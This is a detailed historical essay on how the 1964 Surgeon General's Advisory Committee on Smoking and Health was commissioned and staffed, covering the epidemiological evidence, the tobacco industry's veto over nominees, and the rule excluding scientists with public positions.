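# How the 1964 Surgeon General's Advisory Committee judged that smoking causes lung cancer

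## Why the Surgeon General ordered another review of smoking in 1962

The Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health consisted of ten outside scientists who reviewed the medical evidence on tobacco for the United States government between November 1962 and December 1963. The Public Health Service, the federal agency headed by the Surgeon General, staffed the committee. The committee's report, *Smoking and Health*, came out on 11 January 1964. Its best-known finding was that "cigarette smoking is causally related to lung cancer in men". The committee added that the effect of cigarettes far outweighed all other factors, and that the data for women, though less extensive, pointed the same way.

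*The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014), a Surgeon General's report that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1964 report, notes that earlier reviews had anticipated the committee's finding. A historical study, *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, counts two statements by a Surgeon General and at least two by groups of scientists that called cigarettes a cause of lung cancer before the committee existed. The government still asked ten people to spend more than a year on the question, partly for political reasons and partly because of the kind of evidence involved, which requires a few terms to explain.

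### The evidence and its weak point

Researchers could not run an experiment that randomly assigned people to smoke for decades, so they observed people who had chosen for themselves whether to smoke. They did this in two ways.

In a retrospective study, which epidemiologists now call a case-control study, the researcher asks patients with lung cancer and a comparable group without it about their past smoking, then compares the answers. This is quick because the cancers have already happened. *When truth is unwelcome*, by Thun, counts five such studies within nine months around 1950, and *Introduction, Summaries, and Conclusions*, the opening part of the 1964 report, counts 29 on lung cancer since 1939. But the results depend heavily on memory and on the choice of comparison group. A man who knows he has lung cancer may recall his smoking differently from a man in hospital with a broken leg.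 And if the comparison patients smoke less than men in general, the study will overstate the link between smoking and lung cancer.

In a prospective study, now called a cohort study, researchers record what a large number of people smoke, then count who dies of what. The answers are recorded before the deaths occur, so a diagnosis cannot influence them. Such a study must follow many people for a long time. The American Cancer Society's study followed 187,783 men for 44 months and recorded only 448 lung cancer deaths.

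Researchers usually express the result of a prospective study as a mortality ratio, which is the number of deaths observed among smokers divided by the number expected if they had died at the same rates as non-smokers of their ages. A ratio of 1 means no difference. In an invented example, lung cancer kills 1 in 10,000 non-smokers in their fifties each year, and 3 in 10,000 of those in their sixties. A study follows 20,000 smokers in their fifties and 10,000 in their sixties for one year. At the non-smokers' rates, 2 of the younger smokers and 3 of the older ones would die of lung cancer, 5 in all. If 50 die of it, the mortality ratio is 50 ÷ 5 = 10. Researchers calculate the expected deaths separately for each age group because older men die of cancer more often whether or not they smoke. Otherwise, a group of smokers who happened to be older would have a higher ratio for that reason alone.

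The real ratios were close to the invented one. Leroy Burney, Surgeon General from 1956 to 1961, reviewed the large studies for the medical profession in *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (Burney, 1959). He reported a ratio of about 10 to 1 for cigarette smokers in both the Cancer Society's study and a study of men who held government life insurance.

A ratio like that establishes an association, a statistical link between an exposure and a disease, but does not by itself establish a cause. The main reason is confounding, in which a third factor influences both the exposure and the disease, so the two can be associated even if neither affects the other. City life was one possible confounder. If city men smoked more and also breathed dirtier air, smokers would get more lung cancer even if tobacco were harmless. A researcher can test this by comparing smokers with non-smokers in the same kind of town.

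An unmeasured factor is much harder to deal with. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, suggested that inherited make-up might influence both who smokes and who gets cancer, an idea known as the constitutional hypothesis. Switching from retrospective to prospective studies doesn't solve this problem, because the men in a prospective study still chose to smoke. If their genes inclined them both to that choice and to cancer, smokers would have a higher cancer rate even if smoking did not cause cancer. Fisher (1958) complained that research since the first findings had consisted "very largely of the repetition of observations of the same kind". That was unfair to the prospective studies, which had removed the problem of relying on memory, but he had a point about his own hypothesis, since even nineteen studies could not rule it out if they all failed to measure the same factor.

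### Who had already called smoking a cause

As late as 1954 the Public Health Service would go no further than "some evidence of a statistical association", a phrase that Time recalled when the Service changed its mind three years later. After that the verdicts came quickly:

- In 1957 the Study Group on Smoking and Health, six scientists whom two federal institutes and two health charities had brought together, reported after six two-day conferences. They held it established "beyond reasonable doubt" that cigarettes were a causative factor in the rise of epidermoid carcinoma, one type of lung cancer.
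- On 12 July 1957 Burney said that the weight of the evidence increasingly pointed to excessive smoking as "one of the causative factors in lung cancer".
- On 28 November 1959, in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, he went further and called smoking the principal factor in the increase of the disease.
- Early in 1962 the Royal College of Physicians of London, whose committee had been at work since April 1959, concluded that cigarette smoking is a cause of lung cancer and bronchitis.

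Britain's Medical Research Council had also called direct cause and effect the most reasonable interpretation of the evidence in 1957. In 1959 the statistician Jerome Cornfield and several colleagues examined the critics' objections in detail. They conceded that there was more to learn, but wrote that it would be a novelty in science to forbid anyone from assessing the evidence until the last possible piece was in.

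In the United States, the judgments against smoking came from a rather small circle, though in hindsight they look like ample authority. Abraham Lilienfeld and Michael Shimkin sat on the Study Group in 1957 and then signed the 1959 review with Cornfield. Cuyler Hammond and Ernst Wynder, who had run leading studies of smoking and cancer, also signed it. Burney's article relied partly on research by his own agency. This doesn't make the conclusion wrong, and people who know a subject have usually worked on it. But a doctor inclined to doubt the conclusion could find no American verdict from scientists who were new to the question.

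### Why the verdicts did not settle the matter

Burney's 1959 article in the Association's journal gave American physicians the government's conclusion. Two weeks later, on 12 December, the journal's editor, John Talbott, published an editorial saying that the research was insufficient and recommending more of it, according to *AMA Takes No Stand Against Smoking*, an account by the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society. The Association did not resolve the question itself. Its leaders announced a committee on smoking in June 1962, but the *Wall Street Journal* later reported that they had dropped the project because they could not find enough qualified people willing to do it.

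The tobacco companies had planned their response in December 1953, when their executives met and worked out a common strategy with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The strategy included the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which began sponsoring research in 1954. When Burney made his first statement in 1957, the committee replied that "Statistical association does not prove cause and effect", according to ABA Journal's *July 12 1957 surgeon general links smoking and lung cancer*. Its scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a well-known researcher. In *A Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory*, Little (1960) told a local cancer association that he and his advisory board had awarded about $3.5 million in grants over six years. He doubted that anyone had enough evidence for a simple cause-and-effect account of lung cancer, and noted that many experiments in which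 animals inhaled smoke had failed to produce the usual human form of the disease.

The industry's statement is logically correct and describes the problem of confounding. But it leaves out what evidence would be enough, and anyone who never specifies this can keep asking for more research indefinitely. According to the CDC, Little's purpose was to create doubt, and the companies' policy for decades was to fund research that would divert attention from cigarettes.

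The argument also found a receptive audience because medicine had learned to think about causes from infectious disease, where an investigator could isolate a single organism and study it in the laboratory. *Medicine and the Public*, a history of the Royal College's report, describes how Ernest Kennaway's work connecting lung cancer with cigarettes, published in Britain in 1947, carried little weight because few people then accepted statistical correlation as a legitimate way to explain a disease. The earlier American verdicts had not fully resolved this difficulty. They were based on a careful weighing of the evidence and on criteria much like those the committee would adopt, but in CDC's judgment the criteria were used less explicitly and less formally. Readers who doubted that an association could establish a cause therefore had little basis for judging the verdicts except the reputations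 of the people who reached them.

The public was not convinced either. The National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health* cites a 1958 Gallup survey in which 44 percent of Americans believed that smoking caused cancer. *Clearing the Air* (LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber, 2024) reports that 38 percent believed it caused lung cancer in 1962. (Charles LeMaistre and Emmanuel Farber were members of the committee, and Donald Shopland worked for it as a teenager.) The questions may have been worded differently, so the drop may not be real, but there is no sign here that Burney's second statement won many people over. About 40 percent of Americans smoked regularly at the time, including more than half of the men.

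### From a letter to a committee

On 1 June 1961 the presidents of the American Public Health Association, the National Tuberculosis Association, the American Heart Association and the American Cancer Society wrote to President Kennedy and asked him to appoint a commission on tobacco. Their letter, which LeMaistre and colleagues reprint, takes the weight of the evidence against smoking as its starting point. The presidents wanted the commission to examine "the social responsibilities of business, of voluntary agencies, and of government" and to recommend ways of protecting the public. They did not ask for another inquiry into whether smoking was harmful, which is closer to what they eventually got.

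Kennedy declined on 29 June. In a reply drafted by the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, he explained that a new commission would go against his policy of abolishing such bodies. Harold Diehl of the Cancer Society wrote to the department's Secretary in September to ask for a meeting with the Surgeon General, and got no answer. In October the Society's board approached an assistant secretary instead, and recommended that the Society publish the letters to the President and the Secretary in the press if this failed too. This time the department passed the request to Luther Terry, Burney's successor as Surgeon General, who met the four organisations on 4 January 1962.

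Terry took up the cause with more energy than his superiors had shown. On 1 February he proposed a national commission to the Secretary, Abraham Ribicoff, with a warning about "many touchy areas" in public relations and the effect on an important industry. Nothing happened. On 16 April he sent a longer proposal, which called for a re-evaluation of the position that Burney had taken in 1959, and he gave seven reasons. New studies were one. The Royal College's report and a shift of medical opinion against smoking were two more. The other four concerned what people were doing or demanding:

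- the health organisations wanted the Service to act;
- Senator Maurine Neuberger had proposed that Congress create a commission of its own;
- Italy had banned tobacco advertising, and companies in Britain and Denmark had curtailed theirs;
- the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising, had asked the Service for technical guidance on the labelling and advertising of tobacco.

That list suggests the trouble was that other parts of government would soon need a scientific position they could rely on if challenged, not that data were scarce. A regulator who wanted a warning on cigarette packets in 1962 would have had to defend it with an article that the editor of the country's leading medical journal had publicly disputed. There was also some confusion about the Service's position. In February Kenneth Endicott, who directed its National Cancer Institute, had told Congress that the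 Service considered the evidence strong enough to justify an intensive educational campaign. LeMaistre and colleagues report that nobody had authorised him to speak for the Service.

The April proposal also sat in the Secretary's office until a journalist questioned the President. On 23 May, L. Edgar Prina of the Washington *Evening Star* asked Kennedy whether he and his health advisers agreed with the studies that tied cigarettes to cancer and heart disease, and what the government should do about it. Kennedy replied, "That matter is sensitive enough and the stock market is in sufficient difficulty" (Kennedy, 1962, *The President's News Conference*). After the laughter, he said that he lacked complete information and promised a fuller answer the following week. The White House then asked for Terry's proposal again and approved it promptly. On 7 June, Terry announced that he would appoint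 an expert committee.

How much credit Prina deserves is debatable. Kennedy (1962), in *The President's News Conference* of 7 June, called the announcement a direct response to Prina's question, and LeMaistre and colleagues doubt that the proposals would otherwise have moved. The National Library of Medicine credits the Royal College's report. These accounts are easy to reconcile, because Terry had a detailed plan by April, with the British report among his reasons for it, and Prina's question forced the White House to take up the plan in May rather than later or never.

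Terry (1983), in *The Surgeon General's first report on smoking and health*, recalled that the President also personally promised him during these weeks to allow no political interference. LeMaistre and colleagues place this promise at the press conference of 7 June, but the transcript does not contain it, so the evidence for it is mainly Terry's memory.

### A charge in two phases

Terry's announcement had said that the committee would study the evidence, evaluate it and "make whatever recommendations may be appropriate", but the committee lost the last of these tasks that summer. On 24 July he met representatives of the health organisations, the American Medical Association, several federal agencies and the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm. They agreed to divide the work, and he would also consult them about the committee's membership.

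Phase I would be an objective assessment of the nature and size of the health hazard. An expert committee would critically review all the available data, do no new research, and give the Surgeon General a technical report with its conclusions. Phase II would address what to do about the hazard. The Phase I committee would have no responsibility for Phase II, and nobody would decide how to conduct it until the Phase I report was available.

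The stated reasons for the split were that the second phase would need different skills and that many possible measures lay outside the health field and within the powers of other agencies. This was reasonable, since a pathologist has no special insight into regulating advertising. The split probably had other advantages. Scientists who don't have to say what should be done about a finding have less reason to slant it, and the tobacco companies could more easily tolerate an inquiry that had no mandate to propose restrictions on them. The split also left the committee free, in principle, to conclude that Burney was wrong.

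The new review delayed advice on public health measures, even though the Study Group had said in 1957 that the evidence was adequate for considering them and the four organisations had asked for such advice in 1961. The committee members went as far as their charge allowed. They called smoking a hazard serious enough to warrant "appropriate remedial action", but named no remedy. Congress enacted the first one in 1965, when it required a health warning on every cigarette package.

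## How the members were nominated, vetted by interested parties and chosen

When Terry announced the study in June 1962, he said he would choose its experts after consulting government agencies, health and professional organisations, and the tobacco industry. Each organisation consulted could nominate scientists and veto any nominee without giving a reason. A doctor in the Public Health Service then picked the committee, mostly from the nominees nobody had vetoed.

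### The two meetings in July

Terry met the organisations on 24 July and again on 27 July. LeMaistre and colleagues name eleven visitors:

- The American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the National Tuberculosis Association each sent one official.
- Two people came from the American Medical Association and one from a college of chest specialists.
- The President's Office of Science and Technology, the Federal Trade Commission and the Food and Drug Administration sent one person each.
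- George Allen, president of the Tobacco Institute, and Little, of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, came for the cigarette companies.

Terry brought James Hundley, an assistant surgeon general, and Peter Hamill, an epidemiologist who worked on air pollution for the Service.

Other accounts give slightly different guest lists. The Advisory Committee's 1964 report lists the same organisations for 24 July, except Little's research committee. In 1983, Terry added the Departments of Agriculture and Commerce and the Federal Communications Commission for 27 July. According to the National Library of Medicine, all four organisations that wrote to Kennedy made nominations, but the American Public Health Association is missing from both detailed July lists.

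The only discrepancy that matters much is about Little's research committee. Hamill wrote in his notes on the selection that he had chosen two men whom Little's committee had first recommended (he got its name slightly wrong). The committee was evidently proposing people, so LeMaistre and colleagues are probably right that Little took part.

On 24 July the participants agreed that the committee would have about a dozen members who were good at interpreting data in particular fields. No member could sit as the representative of an organisation, and nobody who had already taken a strong public position on smoking and health could serve. The participants then had three days to find names.

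By the end of the second meeting they had a master list of 155 scientists and physicians. Terry, however, later recalled that he and his staff had given the visitors a list of 150 people and invited them to delete any they objected to. The industry would have had less influence if it could only remove names from a government list than if it could add them. But the committee wrote, within eighteen months of the meeting, that the participants had compiled the list themselves, and Hamill's note about the industry's two nominees fits that version better.

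The representatives then screened the whole list. Terry told them they could remove a name "for whatever reason" and asked for their answers by 3 August, although the 1964 report says the screening lasted a month. When they had finished, 150 names remained.

### Whether the industry struck anyone

Only five names, about 3 percent of the list, disappeared, so the tobacco industry struck at most five people and probably none.

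Hamill, the main witness, said that the industry's representatives had not asked for anyone to be removed. LeMaistre and colleagues report this, and Shopland repeated it in an interview with the Cancer History Project for the sixtieth anniversary of the committee's report. Shopland and his co-authors had asked Hamill about the five, and Hamill had replied that somebody else eliminated them.

Hamill was in a good position to know, because he attended the July meetings and worked from the list that came out of them. LeMaistre and colleagues are also fiercely critical of the tobacco companies elsewhere in their book, so they had good reason to report a purge if they had heard of one. But if Hamill told his co-authors this while they were preparing the book, he was recalling events some forty years old. He had also chosen the members himself, which gave him a stake in the fairness of the process.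 Shopland says someone would still have to find the original list in the archives, so his account relies on Hamill's memory rather than on marked-up copies.

Eugene Guthrie, who replaced Hamill as head of the staff partway through the study, told an interviewer for the LBJ Presidential Library (1990) that "Each side had the opportunity to blackball anyone they wished for whatever reasons". He didn't say whether either side used that opportunity. He had also joined after the appointments, and he remembered twelve or fourteen members when there were ten. The committee's own report and Terry's recollections likewise describe the right to strike names without mentioning who exercised it. So nobody contradicts or independently confirms what Hamill said.

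It is also unclear whether the five were vetoed in the ordinary sense. LeMaistre and colleagues write that they failed to meet the criteria, which suggests that somebody remembered a speech or an article that broke the public-position rule. Shopland's wording suggests that an organisation simply objected. Both could be true, since an organisation might have objected to a man because of his public statements. Nobody had to give a reason for objecting, so the reasons may never have been recorded.

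The industry hardly needed its veto. Before they gathered names, the representatives had agreed on the public-position rule, which disqualified the scientists the companies would most have wanted to keep out, such as Hammond and Wynder, who had both signed the 1959 review.

### How Hamill got from 150 names to ten

The veto removed five nominees, and Hamill removed nearly all the rest. On 24 August Terry announced that Hamill, who was 36, would be the study's medical coordinator. Terry also authorised him to approach candidates, judge them himself and offer places orally. None of the nominees yet knew they were being considered.

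Hamill sorted the names by discipline, from biochemistry to surgery and statistics. He cut the list to 118 and then to 69 as the leading candidates in each field emerged. LeMaistre and colleagues print his notes explaining what he was looking for.

The first requirement was lack of bias. A candidate had to be acceptable to every organisation that Terry had consulted, and Hamill had to believe that he was "still very open" on the subject, professionally and personally. Having kept quiet in public was not enough. The second requirement was competence in the candidate's own field, which Hamill distinguished from prestige. Hamill was willing to accept people who were only potentially expert on smoking.

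He also wanted members who could consider factors such as smoking, air pollution, infection and inherited constitution together. This was sensible because a specialist in tobacco smoke alone could easily overlook confounding.

Hamill rated intelligence highest among personal qualities. He quoted Endicott, of the National Cancer Institute, as saying that one candidate was so smart that he would make an important contribution even if he were a shoemaker. Hamill also looked for people who could argue a point, had bold ideas and would do their share of the work. He tried to mix temperaments, and reported that he had several very nice people, "several great dissenters", some fiery men and some calm ones.

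A few of the criteria were more about how the committee would look to outsiders. Hamill considered the standing of the members' universities and wanted one man from each major section of the country. He also wanted at least one man whom the industry's research committee had recommended first, and he chose two, without naming them in his notes. The industry's veto could only keep people out, but this criterion put men it had recommended on the committee. The rules forbade the two men to represent the industry or anyone else, and the Cancer Society had been as free to veto them as the industry had been to veto other nominees.

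William Gardner, Henry Kaplan, Mortimer Spiegelman and Walsh McDermott declined to serve. Hamill had wanted McDermott as chairman. Spiegelman, a statistician at the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company, proposed that William Cochran of Harvard take his place. McDermott urged Hamill to take Charles LeMaistre, who was on the original list.

Some of those who eventually joined had at first turned Hamill down because they were busy and had already served on plenty of committees. Hamill told them that Terry was offering almost unconditional support, and a couple replied that they had heard this before. LeMaistre recalled that "Peter assured us that we would be free and uninhibited", according to the Los Angeles Times obituary *Peter Hamill, 80; director of report linking smoking, cancer*. Hamill also agreed with each man that every member would take responsibility for at least one major area of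 the evidence and that the committee would have to approve the final report unanimously.

Seven of the ten members came from the original list. The other three were Cochran, Stanhope Bayne-Jones and John Hickam. LeMaistre and colleagues write that the parties that had compiled the list approved them unanimously. The 1964 report gives a simpler account, in which Terry selected all ten from the final list.

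The industry's consent mattered more for these three. A man whose name a representative struck in July was one of 155 and would probably never have served anyway, whereas an objection to Cochran would have excluded someone Hamill was about to appoint.

The refusals also conflict with Terry's recollection that the first ten men selected all agreed to serve. He may have been thinking of his formal letters of invitation. LeMaistre's was dated 14 September, and Hamill had finished negotiating with the final ten before he recommended them. Yet Hamill's notes list Spiegelman among the men he had already recommended, so at least one refusal seems to have come late.

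Terry approved all ten of Hamill's names and sent them to the White House, which approved them all. The committee's report does not mention the White House's approval, but Guthrie also remembered it. The President therefore had the final say over who would serve, though by Terry's account he had promised not to interfere politically. There is no sign that he changed any of the names.

Terry, who appointed the committee, had not followed its rule against taking a public position on smoking either. In April 1962 he had called cigarettes a major cause of the increase in lung cancer, and Newsweek (1963) repeated this while the committee was still at work. The Service nevertheless withdrew Herman Kraybill, its intended executive director and eleventh member, after he told a reporter much the same thing. Two further places were left empty in case the committee needed them, and on 28 October Terry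 announced the ten members.

### The ten members and their ties

The posts and fields below follow the committee's own report. The last column shows how each man reached the committee.

| Member | Post | Field | Route to the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanhope Bayne-Jones | Retired; former dean, Yale School of Medicine | Nature and causes of disease in human populations | Outside the original list |
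| Walter Burdette | Head of surgery, University of Utah | Surgery; genetics | Original list |
| William Cochran | Professor of statistics, Harvard | Statistics applied to biological problems | Suggested by Spiegelman |
| Emmanuel Farber | Chairman of pathology, University of Pittsburgh | Experimental and clinical pathology | Original list |
| Louis Fieser | Professor of organic chemistry, Harvard | Chemistry of cancer-causing hydrocarbons | Original list |
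| Jacob Furth | Professor of pathology, Columbia | Cancer biology | Original list |
| John Hickam | Chairman of internal medicine, Indiana University | Internal medicine; heart and lung physiology | Outside the original list |
| Charles LeMaistre | Professor of internal medicine, University of Texas Southwestern | Lung diseases; preventive medicine | Original list; backed by McDermott |
| Leonard Schuman | Professor of epidemiology, University of Minnesota | Health and its relation to the environment | Original list |
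| Maurice Seevers | Chairman of pharmacology, University of Michigan | Anaesthetics and habit-forming drugs | Original list |

Although the main evidence came from studies of populations, Schuman was the only professor of epidemiology and Cochran the only statistician. The others had spent their careers mostly in laboratories, hospitals and medical schools. This left much of the technical judgment to two people, but it probably helped the committee's authority among doctors. The industry usually replied that the evidence was merely statistical, and it was hard to dismiss a verdict from pathologists, a surgeon and a chemist that way.

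The National Library of Medicine points out that no member came from psychology or the social sciences, although the committee later wrote a chapter on the psychological and social aspects of smoking and had to rely on outside advisers for it. All ten members were men, and Shopland did not know whether the list of 155 had included any women.

Five of the ten members smoked, according to PBS's *This surgeon general's famous report alerted Americans to the deadly dangers* (2018). Guthrie remembered that three were practically chain-smokers. Neither account names them. The proportion of smokers was about the same as among American men, but some critics thought the Service should have disqualified smokers. Shopland accepts that the smokers began with a bias, because people who smoked did not want to believe the evidence. If he is right, the bias ran against the conclusion they eventually reached,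 which makes it more persuasive.

Possible financial ties to the tobacco industry are harder to assess. Neither the rules of 24 July, as LeMaistre and colleagues report them, nor Hamill's notes mention research grants from tobacco companies. Yet a scientist could have accepted a grant from Little's committee without ever taking a public position on smoking. The short biographies in the 1964 report give the members' posts and fields but not their sources of funding, so readers could not have learned from the report whether any of the ten had received tobacco money.

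An interviewer asked Guthrie whether some members were more allied with the industry and others with the Cancer Society. He said yes and called them "a strange group of bedfellows", but gave no names or examples. He could have meant grants, friendships or which organisation had nominated whom, so his answer is not evidence that the industry was paying any member.

At least one member, Burdette, took the industry's preferred alternative explanation seriously. Shopland recalled that Burdette's work on the cancer chapter put too much emphasis on genetic and constitutional factors. Burdette was a geneticist as well as a surgeon, which is enough to explain this emphasis without assuming an improper motive. His views suggest that Hamill had not quietly filled the committee with people who were certain to blame cigarettes.

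### What the veto achieved and what it risked

The veto made it harder for the tobacco companies to accuse the committee of bias. Their representatives had seen the names and could have struck any of them without giving a reason, so if the companies had later called a member prejudiced, they would have had to explain why they let him through. Shopland says that the industry had essentially approved all ten members. That is fair for the three late additions but a little strong for the other seven, whom the industry had only left on a list with more than a hundred others. LeMaistre and colleagues report that the companies later praised Terry's fairness in carrying out the plan for the study.

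Other people distrusted the committee because of how its members were chosen. In November 1962 a couple from Hopkins, Minnesota, wrote to Terry to ask how a committee selected partly from the tobacco industry's nominees could be unbiased. A woman in Kentucky had already told him she thought the committee was a sham.

Whether this distrust would do lasting damage depended on the verdict. Once the committee had found against cigarettes, the industry's role in choosing its members could only make the finding more credible. If the committee had cleared them, that role would have looked like the reason, and few people who already distrusted the industry would have believed the result. Terry's arrangement therefore protected a verdict against cigarettes much better than one in their favor, though he was not supposed to know the verdict in advance.

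The more serious objection is that a veto given without reasons can do unnoticed harm. An organisation could have struck the three ablest epidemiologists without drawing attention, because the remaining list would have looked as distinguished as before. Only five names were removed in 1962, but this depended on the organisations' restraint or their satisfaction with the list. Nothing in the procedure would have exposed a party that behaved worse. Terry could have asked for a confidential written reason for each strike, which would have preserved most of the political benefit and left a record for later readers to check.

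Giving every party a veto, and not just the industry, also affected who could be chosen. In an invented list of 30 candidates, 10 lean towards blaming cigarettes, 10 are undecided and 10 lean against. If only the industry can strike names, it removes the first group, and half of the remaining 20 lean against blaming cigarettes. If the health charities can strike names too, they remove those 10, and only the undecided candidates remain. Three health charities had no more power over a nominee than the Tobacco Institute had alone, since one objection was enough to remove anybody.

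This is fair to the parties, but it can misrepresent the state of expert opinion. Suppose instead that 20 of the 30 candidates lean towards blaming cigarettes, 8 are undecided and only 2 lean against. The same strikes leave the 8 undecided candidates, and the panel appears to stand midway between two views, although one has ten times the support of the other. Giving every party a veto therefore helps whichever side has the weaker case. The panel can still reach the right answer, because the evidence can persuade undecided scientists, but they need time to learn what the excluded ones already know.

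The industry had a better opportunity to influence the report through its nominations than through its veto. The ten members had agreed to approve the final report without dissent, so each could block a finding, a far greater power than any organisation had over the list of candidates. A member determined to protect cigarettes could have stopped or weakened the verdict on lung cancer. Guthrie recalled that the members reached that verdict unanimously, so the two men first proposed by the industry's research committee must have agreed to it.

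## Why scientists with public positions were excluded, and what that cost

Terry and the organisations he consulted wanted a committee that nobody could accuse of having prejudged the question, so they barred anyone who had declared a view on smoking. This excluded most of the people who understood the evidence, because they had already published their views on it.

### The rule and the people it kept out

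Accounts differ on how strict the rule was. LeMaistre and colleagues report that the July meeting ruled out people who had taken "a strong public position either pro or con". The Advisory Committee's own report omits the word "strong" and describes eliminating "any persons who had taken a public position on the questions at issue". The New York Times described the rule as excluding all scientists who had "already taken a stand".

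The word "strong" could have greatly affected whom the rule excluded. Alton Ochsner, a surgeon who had spoken out against smoking since the late 1930s, plainly had a strong position. A statistician who had published a mortality ratio and called smoking the most likely explanation for it also had a position, but he had reached it through his work. A narrow reading would have excluded Ochsner and perhaps kept the statistician.

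The organisers seem to have preferred the broad reading. Shopland, the committee's former staff member, told the Cancer History Project that the rule "pretty much eliminated anybody who had done any work" on smoking and health, because publishing the work meant taking a stand. These were some of the people it ruled out:

- Hammond and his colleague Daniel Horn had run the American Cancer Society's prospective study.
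- Harold Dorn of the Public Health Service had run a similar study of 248,000 veterans.
- Wynder had published one of the retrospective studies of 1950 with Evarts Graham.
- Cornfield, Lilienfeld, Shimkin and William Haenszel had signed the 1959 review that answered the critics.

On the other side, the rule also disqualified Little and Joseph Berkson, a Mayo Clinic statistician who favoured a constitutional and hereditary explanation of lung cancer.

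Some of these men faced a second obstacle, because no committee member could represent an organisation. Dorn, Cornfield and Haenszel worked for the Public Health Service, and Hammond worked for the Cancer Society. Terry might have passed over all four even if they had published nothing. The public-position rule mattered more for an academic such as Lilienfeld, who was a professor at Johns Hopkins.

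The rule kept scientists who had taken public positions out of the committee's meetings and votes, but the committee could still ask any of them for help. In its report, it thanked Hammond, Horn, Dorn, Cornfield, Haenszel and Lilienfeld, as well as Little and Berkson.

### The removal of Herman Kraybill

On 24 August 1962 Terry announced that Herman Kraybill would be the study's executive director. Kraybill had been a research scientist in government and industry since 1936, mainly in nutrition, and now worked at the National Cancer Institute. Soon afterwards he told a reporter from his home area that current information "definitely suggests tobacco is a health hazard". He also rated damage to the heart and lungs at 1 for non-smokers, 2 for pipe and cigar smokers, and 6 or 7 for cigarette smokers.

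By 6 September, Hill & Knowlton had quoted the interview in a confidential memorandum to the Tobacco Institute's members. The memorandum shows that the companies had noticed Kraybill's remarks, but not that they asked Terry to remove him. He lost the post before the committee first met in November. LeMaistre and colleagues write in one place that he had to step down, but they also quote a 2002 letter in which Hamill wrote that Terry had fired him.

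Kraybill lost his job over a remark to a reporter that was milder than the published position of his employer, the Public Health Service. In 1959 Burney, then Surgeon General, had told the medical profession that smoking was the principal factor in the increase of lung cancer, and the committee later confirmed that the Service had not changed its position since.

There was still a case for removing Kraybill, because the executive director would have supervised the staff who found and summarised studies for the members, and the companies could have quoted him against any summary they disliked. But removing him only dealt with what he had said. He presumably held the same opinion when Terry appointed him, and if he had declined the interview, he would have run the staff while holding it.

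The Service never filled the post of executive director, although Hamill asked repeatedly. He spent about a year trying to recruit Paul Kotin, another official of the National Cancer Institute, and meanwhile did the job himself on top of his own work as medical coordinator. The Service lent him administrative staff from other agencies, but LeMaistre and colleagues describe them as too few and of limited talent.

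After nine months Hamill was exhausted and had three ruptured discs in his neck. LeMaistre and colleagues blame the workload for both, though its link to the discs is less obvious. On his doctor's orders, Hamill stopped working full-time in early August 1963, five months before the report came out. By then the members had made many of the scientific decisions but had not begun the formal writing and editing.

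Guthrie took over without a handover from Hamill. Mildred Bull, whom the Service had hired as Hamill's secretary, was the one who knew the state of the work. Hamill had earlier threatened to resign unless the Service promoted her. He later told Guthrie that he had no experience putting a book together and wished Guthrie could have come sooner.

The public-position rule was only partly responsible for this. It removed one official from the study in September 1962, and the Service then had almost a year to find another who had not spoken publicly about tobacco. But the rule probably made the search harder, since the people best prepared to direct such a study were also the most likely to have commented on the subject.

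### Rutstein's protest

David Rutstein, of the department of preventive medicine at Harvard Medical School, objected to the rule before Terry had announced any appointments. On 20 August 1962 he wrote to Walter Rosenblith at the White House that the government apparently wanted "a popularity contest" rather than "a scientific evaluation".

 

He argued that in so long a controversy "almost everyone who has been concerned with the problem has taken a stand". To produce a report as definitive as the Royal College's, he thought, the committee needed the best scientists, whether or not they had taken one. He also feared an American version of Lysenkoism, in which commercial interests would decide what the public heard as fact. In the Soviet Union, the state had imposed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's rejection of genetics on its biologists.

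LeMaistre and colleagues report that many others shared Rutstein's views. Two of his Harvard colleagues, Cochran and Fieser, nevertheless joined the committee. LeMaistre and colleagues also write that the committee's conclusions did not bear out the fears, and this is true of the fear that commercial interests would dictate the verdict. But the correct verdict doesn't prove that excluding the best-informed scientists was harmless, because the evidence on lung cancer was strong enough by 1962 that a weaker panel might also have reached it.

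### The argument for the rule

The case for the rule rests on three premises:

1. Critics had been able to dismiss earlier verdicts as the work of partisans.
2. A verdict from people with no declared view is harder to dismiss.
3. Able scientists can learn an unfamiliar literature well enough to judge it.

If all three are true, a committee of newcomers gains a lot of credibility and loses little accuracy, but each is open to challenge.

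The earlier panels were open to the charge of partisanship because the same few names kept appearing on the American verdicts, but the best-documented attacks were on the evidence. Talbott called the research insufficient in his editorial, and the companies dismissed the large prospective studies as "mere statistics". The companies also complained that the Royal College's report contained little that was new and no proof of causation. A committee of scientists new to the subject would have faced the same complaints.

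The industry also prepared its responses to reports before seeing who had signed them. Carl Thompson, a vice president of Hill & Knowlton, disclosed that English associates had told his firm what to expect from the Royal College, and that George Allen of the Tobacco Institute had a statement ready denouncing the study. No choice of members would win over people who prepared their denunciations in advance. The rule could at most deny them one reply, though that might still matter to a doctor or a senator who had not decided whom to believe.

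A verdict from uncommitted people is probably harder to dismiss, if they really are uncommitted. But a scientist can keep quiet because he has never looked at the question, because he dislikes publicity, or because he has a firm opinion and nobody has asked him for it. Nobody had asked Kraybill for his until a reporter called. Hamill understood the problem, and talked with the candidates at their universities for weeks before the first meeting. That was a better test than a search for old speeches, but outsiders had to take his word for the result.

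Stronger evidence also changes who is left to choose from. As it accumulates, more well-informed people reach a conclusion, and those still undecided are increasingly people who have not studied the evidence or who have studied it and still resist. This had already begun by April 1962, when Terry's proposal listed a shift in medical opinion against smoking. Hamill mostly found people who had not studied the evidence, but the rule would also have allowed him to choose determined doubters who had never published their doubts.

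The rule also treats having a conclusion as a bias, but a scientist may reach a conclusion before others do by responding well to the evidence. Graham, for example, had challenged the claim by Ochsner and Michael DeBakey that smoking was connected with lung cancer, but he changed his mind after studying the question with Wynder and concluded that cigarettes were an important factor. Under the rule, his published conclusion would still have counted against him.

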